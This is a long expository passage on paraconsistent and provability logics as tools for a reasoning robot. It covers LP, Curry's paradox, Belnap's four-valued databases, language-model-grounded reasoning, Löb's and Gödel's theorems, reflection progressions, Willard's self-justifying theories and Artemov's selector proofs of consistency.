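Kripke gives the liar sentence no truth value, whereas the philosopher Graham Priest treats it as both true and false. In *LP* (for "logic of paradox"), which Priest published in 1979, a sentence may be true only, false only, or both. LP is a *paraconsistent logic*, one in which a contradiction does not imply every sentence. Priest also defends *dialetheism*, the view that some contradictions are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) warns against confusing paraconsistent logic with dialetheism. A designer can use LP simply because a knowledge base may contain mistakes, and can read "both" as "the robot has grounds for this sentence and for its negation".

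### The tables of LP

Write t for "true only", f for "false only" and b for "both". The conditional A ⊃ B abbreviates "not A, or B".

| A | B | ¬A | A ∧ B | A ∨ B | A ⊃ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | f | t | t | t |
| t | b | f | b | t | b |
| t | f | f | f | t | f |
| b | t | b | b | t | t |
| b | b | b | b | b | b |
| b | f | b | f | b | b |
| f | t | t | f | t | t |
| f | b | t | f | b | t |
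| f | f | t | f | f | t |

These are the strong Kleene rules, with the middle value read as "both" instead of "undefined". A sentence is *at least true* if its value is t or b. An inference is valid in LP if the conclusion is at least true whenever all the premises are.

Suppose one user has told the robot that the striped block is on the floor and another has told it the opposite. Let p be "the striped block is on the floor", with the value b, and let q be "the white block is on the black one", with the value f. Then p and ¬p are both at least true, but q is not, so the contradiction does not imply q.

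The same valuation shows that *modus ponens*, the rule that leads from "A" and "if A then B" to "B", is also invalid for ⊃. Since p ⊃ q has the value b, p and p ⊃ q are both at least true while q is false. The rule that leads from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" is invalid too, as the forum post *Logic of paradox* points out. The post adds that LP counts "if p and not p, then q" as a logical truth but cannot use it to infer anything, and calls the logic pleasant to play with but not particularly useful.

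That verdict is harsh, but LP does lose modus ponens, which was the last step of the robot's four-line proof that the black block is not on the dotted one. From A and "if A then B", LP allows only the weaker conclusion "B, or else A is both true and false".

*Adaptive logics*, which Diderik Batens pioneered in Belgium, recover more classical inferences by using the classical rules until a contradiction turns up. For example, a robot has information that the striped block is not in the box, and that it is either in the box or on the shelf. It concludes that the block is on the shelf. If it later derives from other information that the block is in the box, it withdraws the conclusion about the shelf. Some conclusions remain provisional, however, because in general no program can confirm every conclusion that will survive.

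### The liar and the knower sentence

Kripke's construction also gives a model for LP if "undefined" is read as "both" in the least fixed point. The sentences φ and T⌜φ⌝ still have the same value, so every instance of the truth schema, written with ⊃ in both directions, is at least true. The liar sentence is both true and false. Sentences of pure arithmetic keep their ordinary values, so 0 = 1 is only false and the theory is not trivial. Priest recommended a paraconsistent treatment of truth to artificial intelligence researchers in his 1989 article *Reasoning about Truth*. *Neuro-Symbolic Strong-AI Robots with Closed Knowledge Assumption* (2026) gives the liar sentence the value "both" in a four-valued logic for robots, because negation leaves that value unchanged.

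Knowledge works in a similar way. Using the same possible situations as for Kripke's gaps, we give Kφ the lowest value that φ has in any of them, where f is lowest, then b, then t. If the robot can rule out none of these situations, all seven introspection principles are at least true for every sentence, including the knower sentence β. For instance, A1 (Kφ ⊃ φ) has the value f only when Kφ is t and φ is f, which cannot happen because φ never has a lower value than Kφ. Montague's conclusion, Kβ ∧ ¬Kβ, is also at least true. The robot both knows β and does not know it, but this contradiction implies nothing about blocks.

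The general limit statements "I never know both a sentence and its negation" and "whatever I know is true", which were undefined with gaps, are both at least true in LP. However, the first is also false, since the robot knows both the liar sentence and its negation. The second is hard to use, because the step from "I know that this plan works" to "this plan works" needs modus ponens, which is invalid in LP. LP can express these limit statements without becoming trivial, but the robot can conclude less from them.

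### Curry's paradox

An obvious remedy is to add a conditional that obeys modus ponens. Curry's paradox makes this difficult. Let π be any sentence, such as "the striped block is on the floor", and let → be the new conditional. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence κ equivalent to T⌜κ⌝ → π, or "if this sentence is true, then the striped block is on the floor". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017) gives the following argument:

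1. T⌜κ⌝. Supposition.
2. T⌜κ⌝ → π. From 1, by the truth schema and the definition of κ.
3. π. From 1 and 2, by modus ponens.
4. T⌜κ⌝ → π. Lines 1 to 3 derive π from the supposition, so the conditional holds without it.
5. T⌜κ⌝. From 4, by the definition of κ and the truth schema.
6. π. From 4 and 5, by modus ponens.

Since π was arbitrary, the theory is trivial. The argument never uses negation, so Peter Geach concluded in 1955 that "a queer sort of negation" would not be enough to save the truth schema.

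A version of the argument that uses knowledge replaces κ with "if I know this sentence, then the striped block is on the floor". This version needs only the principle that what the robot knows is true and the rule that it knows whatever it proves. So the robot can derive any claim about the blocks from principles about its own knowledge, even if it has no contradictory reports.

LP's own conditional, ⊃, avoids Curry's paradox because it does not obey modus ponens. The Curry sentence κ must have the same value as the conditional from κ to π. If π is false only, κ can have the value b in LP, since b ⊃ f is also b. The logic RM3, whose table Shores (2017) gives in notes on Priest's textbook, restores modus ponens by changing two entries, so that t → b and b → f are both f. But κ then has no possible value when π is false only, because t → f is f, b → f is f, and f → f is t.

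### Doing without modus ponens

In 2015 Jc Beall proposed doing without a conditional that obeys modus ponens. He accepts lines 4 and 5 but not line 6. This has the advantage of treating the liar and Curry's paradox alike. The liar makes a theory trivial only if a sentence and its negation together imply everything, and Curry's sentence does so only if modus ponens holds. Both rules fail on the same valuation, where p is both true and false and q is only false.

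Beall answers the charge that losing modus ponens cripples reasoning by treating logic as a limit on what one may accept and reject together. A weaker rule can still exclude some combinations. In LP, for example, a robot that accepts A and A ⊃ B may not reject both B and "A is both true and false". It must choose between them, and logic does not determine which. The choice will usually be easy for sentences about blocks, but the robot has to make it at every step of a long plan.

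### Counting how often an assumption is used

The proof uses the supposition in line 1 twice, first to derive line 2 and then, together with line 2, to derive line 3. Elia Zardini and others reject *contraction*, the rule that lets two uses of an assumption count as one. Without contraction, the first three lines show only that π follows from the supposition taken twice, which gives T⌜κ⌝ → (T⌜κ⌝ → π) instead of line 4.

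The robot would have to keep count of its assumptions, and the connective "and" would split into two. With the first, "A and A" supplies A twice, so it is stronger than A. With the second, "A and A" is equivalent to A, but "A, and if A then B" no longer implies B. People reuse facts without noticing, and a robot that plans two moves may need the same fact for both, such as that the black block is on the floor. The designer would want to exempt such ordinary facts from the restriction.

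Field's theory, and an earlier theory that Beall published in 2009, allow the supposition to be used twice but reject the step from line 3 to line 4. In these theories, "if A then B" requires more than B following from A. Some defenders explain this with impossible worlds. Even if B holds in every possible world where A holds, "if A then B" may fail because A holds without B in some impossible world. This weakens hypothetical planning. The robot may suppose that it removes the black block and infer that the tower falls, but not be entitled to conclude "if I remove the black block, the tower falls".

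### Giving up the chaining of inferences

Pablo Cobreros, Paul Égré, David Ripley and Robert van Rooij keep the truth tables of LP but change the definition of validity. On their *permissive* definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an inference is valid if the premises are never all true only (t) while the conclusion is false only (f). Every classically valid inference is valid on this definition. If one had a counterexample, its premises and conclusion would, by monotonicity, keep their values when we replaced every b among the atomic sentences with t or f, and this would give a classical counterexample.

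Modus ponens and even the inference from a contradiction to any sentence are therefore valid. The theory avoids triviality because valid inferences do not always combine into a longer valid inference. The liar sentence and its negation both have the value b, so neither is ever false only, and the theory proves both. The inference from these two sentences to 0 = 1 is also valid, but it does not establish 0 = 1, because its premises would have to be true only. Similarly, lines 4 and 5 of Curry's argument hold and modus ponens is valid, yet line 6 does not follow.

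The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Curry's Paradox* reports Ripley's defence of this result. It may be incoherent to reject A, and also incoherent to accept A while rejecting B, but someone can avoid both by rejecting B while neither accepting nor rejecting A. The result is still a serious problem for a machine that stores its conclusions for later use. A mathematician relies on lemmas proved earlier, and a robot plans from facts it derived yesterday. In this logic, such reuse is safe only if the intermediate conclusion cannot be both true and false, so the robot would have to track which conclusions depend on sentences that can be both.

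Another version of the paradox supports the last two strategies. Let ν be the sentence "the inference from this sentence to π is valid". If we suppose ν, then the inference from ν to π is valid, so π holds. We have now derived π from ν, so that inference does seem valid. That makes ν true, and π follows. This argument uses no conditional. *Two Flavors of Curry’s Paradox* (2013) argues that solving the paradox for conditionals does not automatically solve it for validity, and that the second version may require a change in the structure of validity itself. A robot that can state which of its own inferences are valid therefore needs more than a carefully chosen conditional to avoid the paradox.

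### Meyer's relevant arithmetic

*Relevant logics* reject the inference from a contradiction to an arbitrary sentence because the premises have nothing to do with the conclusion. In the 1970s Robert Meyer added the axioms of PA to one of them, R. R has a conditional that obeys modus ponens, and everything provable in R is at least true under the RM3 tables. This gives an elementary proof that Meyer's arithmetic does not prove every sentence.

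One model of arithmetic has only two numbers, 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. An equation has the value b (both true and false) if its two sides are equal in this model, and f (false only) otherwise. The axiom "0 is not the successor of any number" then has two instances. The successor of 0 is 1, so "1 = 0" is f and its negation is t (true only). The successor of 1 is 0, so "0 = 0" and its negation are both b. Both instances of the axiom are therefore at least true. So are the other axioms, including induction, because a property that holds of 0 and passes from each number to its successor holds of both numbers. The rules of inference preserve being at least true, so every theorem is at least true. The equation 0 = 1 is false only, so it is not a theorem.

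The argument uses only finite tables, so PA can carry it out, but PA cannot prove the same thing about itself unless PA is inconsistent. Models with more numbers show that Meyer's arithmetic proves no false equation between particular numbers. These results do not show that Meyer's arithmetic is consistent, since 0 = 0 and its negation both count as true in the model.

If Meyer's arithmetic had contained every theorem of PA, PA could not have proved 0 = 1 either, and so would have been consistent. Harvey Friedman and Meyer showed in 1992 that it does not contain them all. Their proof uses the complex numbers, which satisfy every axiom of PA except the one saying that 0 is not a successor, since 0 is the successor of −1. Induction holds because any set of complex numbers defined by an arithmetical formula is either finite or leaves out only finitely many numbers. Every theorem of Meyer's arithmetic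 that can be stated without negation or a conditional is also true of the complex numbers. Friedman and Meyer found a statement of this form, about the remainders that squares leave on division, that PA proves but that is false of the complex numbers, so Meyer's arithmetic cannot prove it.

So the elementary proof covers a theory that lacks some ordinary arithmetic. A designer also can't add a truth predicate with the full truth schema, because R accepts contraction and Curry's paradox would make the resulting theory trivial.

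### Databases with conflicting reports

Nuel Belnap's 1977 paper *How a Computer Should Think* concerns a computer that receives information from several sources. For each basic sentence, the computer records whether any source has said it is true and whether any has said it is false. This gives four values: true, false, both and neither. *Paraconsistent Logic* notes that methods for removing contradictions cannot guarantee success, because no general procedure detects them all. A database therefore needs a logic in which an undetected contradiction does not imply every sentence.

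The four values combine in ways that may look odd. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026), which checks its algebra with the proof assistant Lean, lists "A and B" as false when A is "both" and B is "neither". The computer counts "A and B" as reported true only if it has reports that each part is true, and as reported false if it has a report that either part is false. Here it has a report that A is false but no report that B is true, so "A and B" is reported false and not reported true.

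Basu (2026), in *How a computer might think*, reads "neither" as "not known yet", so the conjunction of "both" and "not known yet" is not known yet. He also adds a fifth value, "unknowable". With these two values, unlike with Kripke's gaps, a robot can mark a hopeless question differently from an unfinished proof. A drawback of this distinction is that "A" no longer implies "A or B" if B is not known yet. In Basu's logic, an inference is valid if its conclusion is "true", "both" or "unknowable" whenever all its premises are, which seems an odd choice for a robot that acts on its conclusions. The logic doesn't determine which sentences are unknowable, and no program could decide this in every case.

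Conflicts also arise without bad data. In the *paradox of the preface*, a careful writer believes every claim in a book but also believes that at least one of them is wrong. A robot that believes "some of my beliefs are false" is in the same position. Stanisław Jaśkowski's 1948 *discussive logic* offers a different remedy. It treats each participant in a discussion as consistent and accepts whatever at least one of them asserts, but does not allow their assertions to be joined with "and". A robot could keep each belief, and the belief that one of them is false, without asserting that they are all true. But it could not combine one user's report about the black block with another's about the white one, and most plans need such combinations.

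### A language model as the source of reports

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025), Allen, Chhikara and colleagues build a version of Belnap's computer that consults a language model. When the reasoner needs the value of a basic sentence, it asks the model separately whether it can verify the sentence and whether it can refute it. Two positive answers mean a contradiction, and two negative ones mean a gap. The system repeats the questions and stores the majority answer, so that a sentence's value cannot change during a proof. It uses Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment rather than LP. Allen and colleagues prove that the reasoning rules remain sound and complete when the values come from a language model. This guarantees that the conclusions follow from the model's answers, but not that the answers are correct.

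They tested the method on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two benchmarks, using six models from 2024 and 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken. Asking both questions raised macro-F1, a measure of accuracy, by an average of 0.062 over asking only whether the answer was true. But the method gave a definite verdict on only slightly more than half of the pairs, and its score was calculated only on those. With the single question, the models had to judge every pair, so much of the gain may come from skipping hard cases. Asking both questions also took about twice as much time and text.

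About 30 per cent of the pairs came out as contradictions. In a breakdown by topic, GPT models both verified and refuted 59.0 per cent of the claims, and left almost none neither verified nor refuted. Claude models did both for 19.6 per cent of the claims and neither for 30.4 per cent. Differences this large suggest that a "both" result partly reflects how readily a model agrees with a question, not only conflicting evidence about the claim.

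The larger demonstration uses a knowledge base of 200 facts about drugs and 28 rules, some of them deliberately wrong. The reasoner derived 712 further statements, and GPT-4o's answers produced 92 contradictions, including one for each of 25 opioids that a false rule had classified as non-addictive. The rest of the knowledge base remained usable. This shows that the method can locate planted errors. Allen and colleagues did not compare it with a classical reasoner that repairs its contradictions, which they leave to future work.

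### An agent that both knows and does not know

In this approach, a contradiction in the language model's answers counts as a legitimate state rather than an error to repair, though the system flags it. But an agent also has to act. Suppose the robot has a rule to move a block if it knows where the block is and a rule to ask if it does not. If it both knows and does not know, both rules apply. The logic prevents the robot from deriving absurdities but does not determine whether it should move the block or ask.

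The sensible choice depends on the contradiction's source, which the value "both" does not record. If the block's position appears in one log entry and is marked unknown in another, the robot should ask or look, since a wrong move is usually worse than a question. If the contradiction concerns the knower sentence, inspection won't resolve it, and the robot can ignore it because no plan depends on it. The robot should therefore store the source of each claim along with its value.

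Current agents seem to have difficulty asking for the information needed to resolve a conflict. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests language-model agents on conflicts in stored personal memories that the memories themselves cannot resolve. It scores whether an agent notices the conflict, reasons about its source, expresses suitable confidence, seeks the missing information and stays faithful to what is stored. Seeking clarification was the main weakness. When several agents share the work, a conflict may also be lost before any logic can be applied to it. According to *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026), a model can compare two claims held by separate agents only after those agents have retrieved and reported both.

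### Saying that a sentence is false only

Critics object that someone who reasons in LP cannot say that a sentence is false only. A user who hears the robot say "the block is not on the floor" wants to rule out its being there, but in LP, asserting ¬A does not rule out A. Adding "and A is not true" does not help, because the liar sentence is false and not true, yet also true.

Adding a predicate for "false only" creates a new paradox. Let "φ is false only" have the value t if φ is f, and the value f otherwise, and let μ be equivalent to "μ is false only". If μ is t or b, it should be f, and if it is f, it should be t, so no value fits. Theories with truth-value gaps face the same revenge problem. So do the *logics of formal inconsistency*, which began with Newton da Costa's work in Brazil. They add an operator for "A is consistent" and let A and "not A" together imply everything when A is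 consistent. If the operator has the value t when A is t or f, and the value f when A is b, then "not A, and A is consistent" expresses "false only", and the same paradox arises.

Priest replies by distinguishing denying a claim from asserting its negation. To deny A is to refuse to accept it, and a robot can do this without asserting anything. A separate signal for denial would let the robot tell the user that it rejects the claim that the block is on the floor. But denial is an act and not part of a sentence, so the robot cannot use it inside a longer sentence such as "if this report is false only, ask someone else".

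Beall replies by adding rules for particular predicates. If a designer is sure that "on" never both applies and fails to apply to the same pair of blocks, the theory can include a rule that any such contradiction implies every sentence. Sentences of the form On(x, y) are then either only true or only false in every non-trivial model, and the robot can use modus ponens on them again. The method suits arithmetic and facts about grammar, where the designer has good reason to expect no contradictions, but it suits a database of users' reports much less well, because two conflicting reports about the striped block would again make the whole theory trivial.

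## Stating consistency and soundness that cannot be proved

Levels, gaps and paraconsistent logics are all ways of dealing with contradictions. When K stands for provability in PA, no contradiction arises, and the difficulty is proving the consistency and soundness statements.

The formula □φ abbreviates the arithmetical sentence Prov(⌜φ⌝), which means that PA proves φ. The consistency statement, Con(PA), is ¬□(0 = 1). It rules out every contradiction because a theory that proves any contradiction also proves 0 = 1. The *reflection principle* expresses soundness as the schema □φ → φ, with one instance for each sentence φ. The instance for 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(PA), so a theory that proves its own soundness also proves its own consistency.

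### Three conditions on provability

Almost everything that follows depends on three *derivability conditions*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Martin Löb formulated them to replace the more complicated conditions that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays introduced in 1939.

- D1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- D2. PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3. PA proves □φ → □□φ.

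D1 holds because a program can check a proof, and PA proves the result of every such check. D2 holds because a proof of "if φ then ψ" followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added as the last line. D3 is D1 in a form that PA itself can prove, and it takes the most work to establish.

The conditions resemble principles for knowledge. D1 is Perlis's rule that if φ is a theorem, so is Kφ, while D2 corresponds to A4 and D3 to A6. The reflection principle corresponds to A1, and Perlis showed that A1 and the rule together are inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove some instances of the reflection principle. Löb's theorem shows that these instances are not limited to those for strange sentences such as the knower sentence.

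### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Gödel's sentence, "this sentence is not provable", is true and unprovable, but Henkin's, "this sentence is provable", could, as far as its meaning shows, be either true and provable or false and unprovable. Three years later Löb proved more generally that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. Henkin's sentence satisfies this condition, so it is provable.

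For the proof, suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ, or "if this sentence is provable, then φ". PA then proves each of these lines:

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ). Diagonal lemma.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). From 1 by D1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). From 2 by D2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). From 3 by D2.
5. □ψ → □□ψ. D3.
6. □ψ → □φ. From 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → φ. From 6 and the supposition □φ → φ.
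8. ψ. From 7 by the diagonal lemma.
9. □ψ. From 8 by D1.
10. φ. From 7 and 9.

The sentence ψ is Curry's sentence with provability in place of truth. Unlike Curry's argument, this one does not prove every sentence, because the step to line 7 needs □φ → φ, which PA proves only for some φ.

The theorem makes the reflection principle nearly useless inside PA. Before looking for a proof, a robot that reasons in PA can establish "if I can prove that this plan works, then it works" only if it can already prove that the plan works. This is an obstacle for agents trying to rely on their own later reasoning.

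### Gödel's second theorem

Now let φ be the false sentence 0 = 1. The supposition □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is then Con(PA), and Löb's theorem becomes: if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for PA. PA can even prove a version of the theorem about itself. Löb showed that PA proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ, and putting 0 = 1 for φ gives

Con(PA) → ¬□Con(PA).

PA therefore proves that if it is consistent, it cannot prove that it is.

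It also follows that if PA is consistent, so is PA together with the axiom ¬Con(PA). The resulting theory is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent, so even a consistent theory can prove something false about itself.

The second theorem affects all four test statements. Let R be PA together with the robot's stored facts about blocks, and read K as provability in R. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so if there is a sentence that R does not prove, R is consistent. R can prove this implication. R therefore cannot prove the ignorance statement, or any other statement of the form "I cannot prove φ", because each of them implies Con(R). The soundness statement also implies Con(R), and the knower sentence becomes Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to Con(R).

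If "No proof with a code below a million shows where the striped block is" is true, R can still prove it, because checking it takes only a finite number of steps. The robot can act on the fact that it has found no proof so far, even though it cannot prove that none exists. It can also have a separate predicate K whose meaning comes from its axioms, as in Bolander's theory.

### A logic of provability

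Löb's result suggests treating □ as an operator and asking which general laws it obeys. The modal logic *GL*, named after Gödel and Löb, has all propositional tautologies and two further axiom schemas:

□(A → B) → (□A → □B)

□(□A → A) → □A

Its rules are modus ponens and the step from a theorem A to □A. The principle □A → □□A follows from the axioms, so it does not have to be added as one.

Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that these laws are complete. To translate a modal formula into arithmetic, one replaces each letter with a sentence of arithmetic and □ with Prov. Solovay's theorem, as stated in the Alignment Forum's *provability logic*, is that GL proves A if and only if PA proves every translation of A. GL does not prove □p → p, for example, although PA proves some of its translations, such as the one where p is 0 = 0. GL therefore captures what PA can prove about provability in general,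 but does not determine which particular sentences PA proves.

The result also holds for theories other than PA. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Provability Logic*, it is enough that a theory has induction for formulas with bounded quantifiers, proves that 2ˣ exists for every x, and proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number with such-and-such a checkable property".

GL is much easier to work with than arithmetic, because a program can decide whether any given formula is a theorem. The method uses diagrams of worlds connected by arrows. □A is true at a world if A is true at every world it has an arrow to. If a path of several arrows leads from one world to another, there must also be a direct arrow from the first to the second, and no path may go on forever. GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every such diagram.

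The second theorem has a short proof in these terms. Let ⊥ stand for 0 = 1, and suppose ¬□⊥ is true at world w. Then at least one arrow leaves w. If we follow arrows for as long as possible, we reach a world v that no arrow leaves, and an arrow goes directly from w to v. Every sentence of the form □A, including □⊥, is trivially true at v, so ¬□⊥ is false there. Hence □¬□⊥ is false at w.

GL also makes some self-reference unnecessary. In 1975, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that if every occurrence of p in A(p) is inside a □, then some formula B without p is equivalent to A(B), and any two such formulas are equivalent. When A(p) is "p is not provable", B is ¬□⊥, so Gödel's sentence is equivalent to Con(PA), and a designer who works with provability can use Con(PA) instead.

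### Adding the statement and starting again

If a system cannot prove its own consistency statement, we can add that statement as an axiom. Let PA₀ be PA, and let each PAₙ₊₁ be PAₙ with the axiom Con(PAₙ). Each theory proves the consistency of the one before it, but not its own. Their union is PA_ω, and the process continues with PA_ω + Con(PA_ω). Alan Turing studied such sequences, now called *progressions*, in his Princeton dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938).

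Adding Con(R) to the robot's theory R just once lets the robot prove that R does not prove "the striped block is on the floor". If R did prove it, reinterpreting "on" as a different relation that fits the stored facts but leaves the striped block off the floor would turn the proof into a contradiction in PA. The robot can then state its ignorance about R, but not about R + Con(R), the theory in which it now reasons.

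Which sentences a progression can prove depends on what each stage adds. A Π₁ sentence, such as Con(PA), has the form "every number has property ψ", where a program can check whether any given number has ψ.

| Added to theory T at each stage | Form | What the stages can prove between them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Con(T) | Whatever follows from PA and the true Π₁ sentences |
| Local reflection | Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ, for each sentence φ | The same |
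| Uniform reflection | ∀x (Prov_T(⌜φ(x)⌝) → φ(x)), for each formula φ(x) | Every true sentence of arithmetic |

Turing hoped to get further with a form of local reflection, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives an argument that he could not. If T does not prove φ, then "T does not prove φ" is a true Π₁ sentence, and the instance of local reflection for φ follows from it. If T does prove φ, the instance follows from φ itself. So local reflection adds nothing beyond what follows from T and the true Π₁ sentences. By contrast, Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that with uniform reflection, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some stage below the ordinal ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

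Much of the power of these results comes from how one names the stages, so they are less of a way around incompleteness than they sound. PA_ω has infinitely many new axioms, so expressing Con(PA_ω) requires a program that lists them. Many programs produce the same list, and PA may be unable to prove that they do.

Turing's proof uses this. Let θ be the Π₁ sentence ∀x ψ(x), and let U be the union of the theories that the following program lists. At step n, the program checks ψ(0) through ψ(n). If all of them hold, it lists PAₙ. Otherwise it lists U + Con(U). The program has to refer to its own output, which it can do with the same technique that lets a program print its own text. If θ is true, U is PA_ω. If θ is false, U contains its own consistency statement and is therefore inconsistent, by the second theorem. So Con(U) implies θ. PA proves this implication, so the next stage, U + Con(U),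 proves θ.

The earlier consistency axioms are not needed here, because describing the axioms of PA in a peculiar way has the same effect. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, the description "the axioms of PA, and also 0 = 1 if Goldbach's conjecture is false" describes exactly the axioms of PA. The consistency statement based on this description implies the conjecture, so adding it to PA gives a proof. But someone has to know that the conjecture is true before they can know that the description doesn't include 0 = 1. Feferman's theorem has the same circularity.

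A bad name can also make a theory inconsistent. This happens to the union U if a program lists, as part of U, a theory that contains Con(U). A robot that extends its own theory therefore needs a good reason to trust each new name, and no program can recognise all the good ones. The designer can avoid the problem by using only standard names for the ordinals. With these, according to *Feferman Completeness*, the number of reflection steps needed to obtain a theory does measure its strength. The sequence then resembles the hierarchy of truth predicates, since each stage supports the one below it but not itself.

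### Theories that assert their own consistency

Another option is to weaken the theory until the second theorem no longer applies. Dan Willard worked on such theories for many years. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard 2011), he calls a theory *self-justifying* for a given method of proof if the theory is consistent and has a theorem stating that this method derives no contradiction from it.

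The first half of the definition is easy to satisfy by adding the axiom "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this sentence". Unlike Con(PA) added to PA, this axiom asserts the consistency of a system that includes the axiom itself. If the other axioms are those of PA, the resulting system proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. The difficult part is finding other axioms that remain consistent when this one is added.

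Willard weakens what the theory can prove about addition and multiplication. Instead of the function x × y, his language has a relation Mult(x, y, z), which holds when z is the product of x and y. A theory can then prove correct facts about products without proving the *totality* of multiplication, which is the claim that every two numbers have a product: ∀x ∀y ∃z Mult(x, y, z).

Totality matters because coding needs large numbers. Starting from 2 and doubling n times gives a number with about n binary digits, while squaring n times gives one with about 2ⁿ. A theory that does not prove multiplication is total cannot in general prove that these larger numbers exist, so it may be unable to prove that all the sentences and proofs used in Gödel's argument have codes.

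How much totality a theory can keep depends on the method of proof. In *Hilbert-style* proofs, the kind used so far, one may apply modus ponens to any earlier lines. In a *semantic tableau*, one instead assumes the negation of the conclusion, breaks it into simpler cases and looks for a contradiction in each. Tableaux have no modus ponens, so one cannot prove a lemma and then use it in the next proof. Some of Willard's theories prove that every two numbers have a sum and still assert their own consistency for tableau proofs. To assert it for Hilbert-style proofs, his theories have to give up even the claim that every number has a successor.

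These boundaries are fairly sharp. Pavel Pudlák proved in 1985 that a consistent extension of Q cannot prove its own Hilbert-style consistency if a program can list its axioms. Robert Solovay extended this to theories that treat addition and multiplication as relations but prove that every number has a successor. Willard strengthened work by Zofia Adamowicz and Paweł Zbierski to show that natural theories with total multiplication cannot prove even their own tableau consistency.

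Many of the theories can still prove all the Π₁ theorems of PA, once these are rewritten with relations. For instance, they can prove that if z is the product of x and y, then z is also the product of y and x. A block-moving robot might not need the rest of arithmetic, since it deals with a limited number of blocks and moves. The ban on lemmas would limit the robot more, because it would have to build each proof from the axioms alone. Willard makes "I am consistent" an axiom rather than a theorem because a tableau can use only axioms.

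An axiom of this kind gives the robot no evidence that it is consistent. Willard compares the axiom to an instinctive faith that falls short of a full proof. He has to work outside the theories to prove that they are consistent.

In *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, Pakhomov (2019) constructs a theory without a self-referential axiom. It has axioms about sets and, for each number n, an axiom stating that n exists, but it cannot prove that every number has a successor. Each proof uses only finitely many axioms, and any finite set of the theory's axioms has a finite model. Roughly, the theory can use such models to show that no proof ends in a contradiction. This is closer to a real argument for consistency than Willard's axiom is, but the theory is again very weak.

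### Checking one derivation at a time

Sergei Artemov proposes leaving PA as it is and changing what it has to prove. In *The Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2019) and later papers, he represents consistency by a series of sentences instead of the single sentence Con(PA):

0 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1; 1 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1; and so on.

If PA is consistent, it proves each of these sentences by a finite check. Artemov agrees that this alone is too little, since PA must also be able to show that the proofs exist. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2024), he therefore asks for a *selector proof*. This consists of a program s that turns any number x into a proof of the sentence about x, and a proof in PA that s always succeeds. Writing t : φ for "t is a proof of φ", PA has to prove

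∀x (s(x) : "x is not a proof of 0 = 1").

Artemov's program takes a derivation D in PA and finds a bound n on the complexity of its formulas. For each n, PA has a truth predicate Trₙ for sentences of complexity up to n, though it has none for all its sentences. The program then writes out a proof that every axiom in D satisfies Trₙ and that the rules preserve this, so every line of D satisfies it. Since 0 = 1 does not satisfy Trₙ, it is not a line of D. The theory CT has a single truth predicate for all sentences of PA, so one argument of this kind covers every derivation and proves Con(PA). Artemov's program instead produces a separate proof for each derivation, using the Trₙ for that derivation's bound.

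Each derivation may need a more complex predicate than the last, and therefore more of PA's axioms. *Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025) calls a selector proof *compact* if a finite set of PA's axioms is enough for all the proofs that the program produces. A lemma by Elijah Gadsby shows that a compact selector proof could be turned into an ordinary proof of the general statement. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem therefore rules out compact proofs of PA's consistency in PA, but it does not rule out Artemov's proof, which is not compact.

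### Whether this proves that PA is consistent

The disagreement is over whether a selector proof is a proof of consistency, not over the mathematics. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, says that it is, and that Con(PA) is too strong. Con(PA) fails in some non-standard models of PA, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every natural number. In those models, the supposed proof of 0 = 1 has one of these extra elements as its code, so it is not a real proof. Artemov concludes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns a formula that goes beyond consistency. He also argues that Hilbert asked for a procedure that deals with each given derivation, plus a proof that the procedure works.

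According to *Forward* (Chow, 2019), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, the dispute depends on whether any elementary proof of PA's consistency can be rewritten as a proof of Con(PA) in PA. Logicians chose Con(PA) because they believed it could. If they were right, the second theorem excludes all such proofs, whatever happens in non-standard models. Artemov offers his selector proof as a counterexample to that belief, but it is one only if we already accept it as a proof of consistency. Chow finds that view tenable but not new, and notes that many people hesitate to count infinitely many proofs as one. Artemov can answer that his program and its verification are both finite.

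A more serious problem is that a trivial program also passes the formal test. The program checks whether x is a proof of 0 = 1. If x is not, the program writes out the check as a proof of that fact. If x is, the program uses the contradiction to derive "x is not a proof of 0 = 1" anyway. PA can verify that this program always succeeds. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) gives a version for a wide range of theories, and it would work just as well for an inconsistent one. Grobner therefore requires the program to find the axioms that a derivation uses and prove that they are consistent, and shows that set theory (ZF) has selector proofs that meet this requirement.

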